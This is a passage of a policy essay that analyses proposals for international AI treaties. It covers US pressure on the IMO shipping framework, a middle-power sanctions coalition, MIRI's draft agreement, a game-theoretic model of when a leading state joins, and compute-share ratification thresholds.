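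These delegates had already approved the text in April, so its content doesn't explain why they changed sides. American threats probably explain some of the switches, though oil exporters and shipowners had been lobbying against the framework too. The procedure also helped the opponents, because they needed only a simple majority to adjourn the session. That was easier than defeating the text after many of its supporters had committed themselves. Since the framework never came to a vote on adoption, the United States did not have to show whether it would punish dozens of countries at once.

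The framework survived the threats and a US request in March 2026 that the IMO drop it. It came through the spring session unchanged, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his administration had stopped it, and that "while I'm president, there will be no global taxes". By then American delegates were back in the talks. The chair of the US shipping regulator had said in August that any viable proposal must accept liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter.

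The next round ended in London on 4 December 2026 with another postponement. Most countries still backed the two standards and the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that delegates will continue from a weaker text, which replaces the two standards with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified date. Companies that miss the standard could invest in cleaner shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

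The stakes for the United States were low. Zaritsky and Patrick cite an estimate that the framework would cost each American about $15 a year by 2030, and they think Washington objects mainly to a tax that its Treasury neither collects nor spends. Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance rests on a similar principle, and American companies have far more at stake in AI than in shipping fuel. Governments that start an AI treaty should expect at least as much pressure. Threats work best against one state at a time, so a treaty that required members to retaliate together would give each some protection.

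### A coalition of middle powers

In the boldest plan of this kind, middle powers would try to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, without the initial cooperation of the United States or China. The plan is meant to supplement an inspection system such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Members would use penalties to push both countries to accept those inspections.

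The penalties would begin with export controls on AI hardware and software and limits on importing AI services from outsiders. If a state outside the inspection system pursued more dangerous research, members would move on to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. The treaty would link each step to a particular kind of research, so outsiders would know the consequences in advance. All members would act together, which would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

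The plan also has a participation threshold. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world economy and the world's population. The threshold is meant to be low enough for middle powers to reach by themselves and high enough to put pressure on a superpower. Until it was met, members could show one another their willingness without provoking Washington or Beijing.

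On current figures, the European Union and India together would narrowly pass both tests, with a little over a fifth of both the world's economy and its population. But in November they voted on opposite sides of Russia's mild UN resolution on AI. The threshold also measures the wrong thing for a treaty that relies on export controls, because a coalition could pass it without the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan and would then control few of the chips and machines it was supposed to withhold.

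Critics object that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage if they thought superintelligence was only two to five years away. They also argue that even if members shared the costs of retaliation, the United States could still offer each one a separate deal to leave.

A defender of the plan answered the first objection by saying that sanctions could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared military deterrence. In response to the second, he suggested heavy penalties for members that defect, but admitted that the plan depends on governments sincerely believing that superintelligence could destroy them. Less worried governments could be bought off. A member could also be tempted to take the friendlier course that Forethought recommends and help the United States beat China in return for a share of the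 gains.

The shipping vote makes the second objection look strong. Several governments changed their votes on fuel rules because of threats, and joining this plan would mean accepting economic war, and possibly fighting, with a nuclear power. Most lawyers would also reject the claim that AI research is equivalent to an armed attack. The plan's milder measures are more realistic, since some of its trade measures resemble controls that the United States already applies to China.

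### A start by the United States and China

The MIRI draft would start with the United States and China, the leaders in AI. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt on others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, a pause must start with both countries and then extend to others.

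An Executive Council would make decisions, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states might join later. Amending the treaty would require every member's agreement, so the United States and China could each veto changes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council with 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five, other states are elected to the rest, and most decisions need only a majority. The two-member council would be easier for the United States and China to accept, but harder for countries such as India.

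States outside the MIRI agreement would be subject to its penalties. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions". It would normally try sanctions, visa bans and the Security Council first, but could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action. MIRI's *Summary* says the draft is meant to avert military conflict by offering workable alternatives. It may do so between members, but non-members would face the threat of force under a treaty they had not accepted.

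MIRI also sketches how governments might get there, in a series of stages it calls a hypothetical scenario and does not recommend.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two presidents issue a declaration, which includes a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips. |
| 2 | Officials open secure channels. Each country discloses its high-consequence systems confidentially every year and announces large training runs in advance. Other states start voluntary disclosures. |
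| 3 | The two countries lead negotiations on a training limit and test ways to verify it. |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect. |
| 5 and 6 | Researchers work on the safety problems, and governments later allow superintelligence under agreed safeguards. |

The dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 belong to the second stage, although neither government has promised the disclosures that go with them. The scenario suits governments that distrust each other, because the first steps require little of them and each one prepares for the next. But it sets no dates and specifies no event that would move them from exchanging information to accepting limits. Both countries could stay at the second stage indefinitely, while outsiders waited for an agreement they had little part in writing.

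An opinion article in the South China Morning Post suggests that the United States and China sign a treaty that would restrict AI development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, with China included, would judge when that had happened. Such a treaty would require little of either country at first. But the institutes would have to announce that the limit had been reached just when a leading country was close to something very valuable, and its government would have strong reasons to dispute their tests.

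### When a leading state gains by joining

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed security processor that would be attached to AI chips and prove what the chips had been doing. An appendix uses a simple model to examine whether two rivals would keep an agreement based on such proofs. The model can also be used to work out when the leading state would want to enter one.

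Each rival compares the agreement with a race. The agreement is worth 1. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and a catastrophe that harms both sides are each worth 0. If D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is a state's chance of winning if it doesn't, the state prefers the agreement when

W(1 − D)p < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, where W = 1.5 and D = 0.1, cooperation holds as long as neither side thinks it has more than a 74% chance of winning by cheating. Good verification keeps that chance down because the other side finds out about cheating early and starts racing too.

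Before signing anything, a state that is well ahead may already have a high chance of winning. The table shows how much racing is worth to such a state when W is 1.5.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning | 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a leader that expects to win 80% of the time stays out, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the prize were worth less than about 1.39. Aarne and Petrie also note that the weaker state could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the weaker state, so it could give up slightly more than 0.08 of the agreement's value, enough to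 bring the leader in, and still do better than by racing.

Other countries could provide part of what the leading state would want in return for joining. For example, chipmaking countries might guarantee it a supply of chips, or countries with large markets might promise to admit its tested models. Middle powers would have more influence this way than by threatening a state that expects to win everything.

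Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model may make racing look worse than it is, because it treats losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, racing would be worth 1.13 to the same leader, who would then want a larger concession. The result also depends heavily on W, which nobody can measure. American officials who see AI as a contest for global dominance might put W at 2 or more. With an 80% chance of winning, they would then stay out unless they thought the chance of catastrophe was above 37%.

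### A pause that waits for a share of computing power

Suppose a treaty would pause the training of models above a certain size, but only once states holding a set share of the world's AI computing power had ratified it. Suppose also that the United States has 75% of that power, China 15%, and all other states 10%. These rounded figures are close to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for the largest computing clusters.

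| States that have ratified | Their share | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others only | 10% | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| Others and China | 25% | Pause | No pause | No pause |
| Others and the United States | 85% | Pause | Pause | No pause |
| United States and China only | 90% | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| All | 100% | Pause | Pause | Pause |

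If the treaty took effect once states with 20% of the world's computing power had ratified it, it could bind China and the smaller states while the United States went on training with three quarters of that power. China would be conceding the AI race to its rival, so it would be unlikely to ratify before the United States did. The smaller states would lose nothing by ratifying, since they can't start the pause alone.

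A threshold of 50% would require most of the world's computing power to stop, but the United States accounts for that share by itself, so the treaty would bind it while China continued. The Senate rejected a similar bargain on climate by 95 votes to 0 in 1997. China would also have a reason to stay out, because it could catch up while American laboratories stood still. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would reach the American frontier after about six months.

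Only a threshold between 85% and 90% requires both leaders to ratify and no other country. Neither leader can then free ride on the other's pause, because the pause starts only if both ratify, so each has to choose between pausing together and racing. If China has a 20% chance of winning a race, racing is worth 0.27 to it and it gains by ratifying. The United States, with an 80% chance, still prefers racing, which is worth 1.08 to it. To bring in a leader that expects to win, the others would have to offer it concessions or convince it that racing is more dangerous than it thinks.

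If the threshold were 95%, the smaller states could also block the pause by staying out together. A few of them might then demand favours, as Russia did over Kyoto. Naming the two leading states in the clause would be simpler than choosing a percentage. A percentage based on computing power also understates China's importance, because China's share is small even though its laboratories are close to the frontier.

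The treaty could have lighter duties take effect at lower thresholds. Its members might begin reporting incidents and recognising one another's tests once states with 10% had ratified, and pause training only when both leading states had joined. The smaller states would then have a working organisation while they waited, much as the test ban's supporters have their monitoring network. They would also have less reason to fear American retaliation, since an incident-reporting scheme would not threaten American companies' business.

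Somebody would also have to measure each country's share of computing power. Montreal and Kyoto both used figures from a past year, which no holdout could change. Computing power grows so fast that figures from a fixed year would soon be a poor guide to which countries matter, while current figures would let a holdout weaken the treaty by building data centres. If the United States and the smaller states had ratified with 85 units of computing power and China tripled its 15 units to 45, the members' share would fall from 85% to about 65% without any of them leaving. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the American share or the host's. If it counts towards the host's, American companies could lower their country's share by building abroad.
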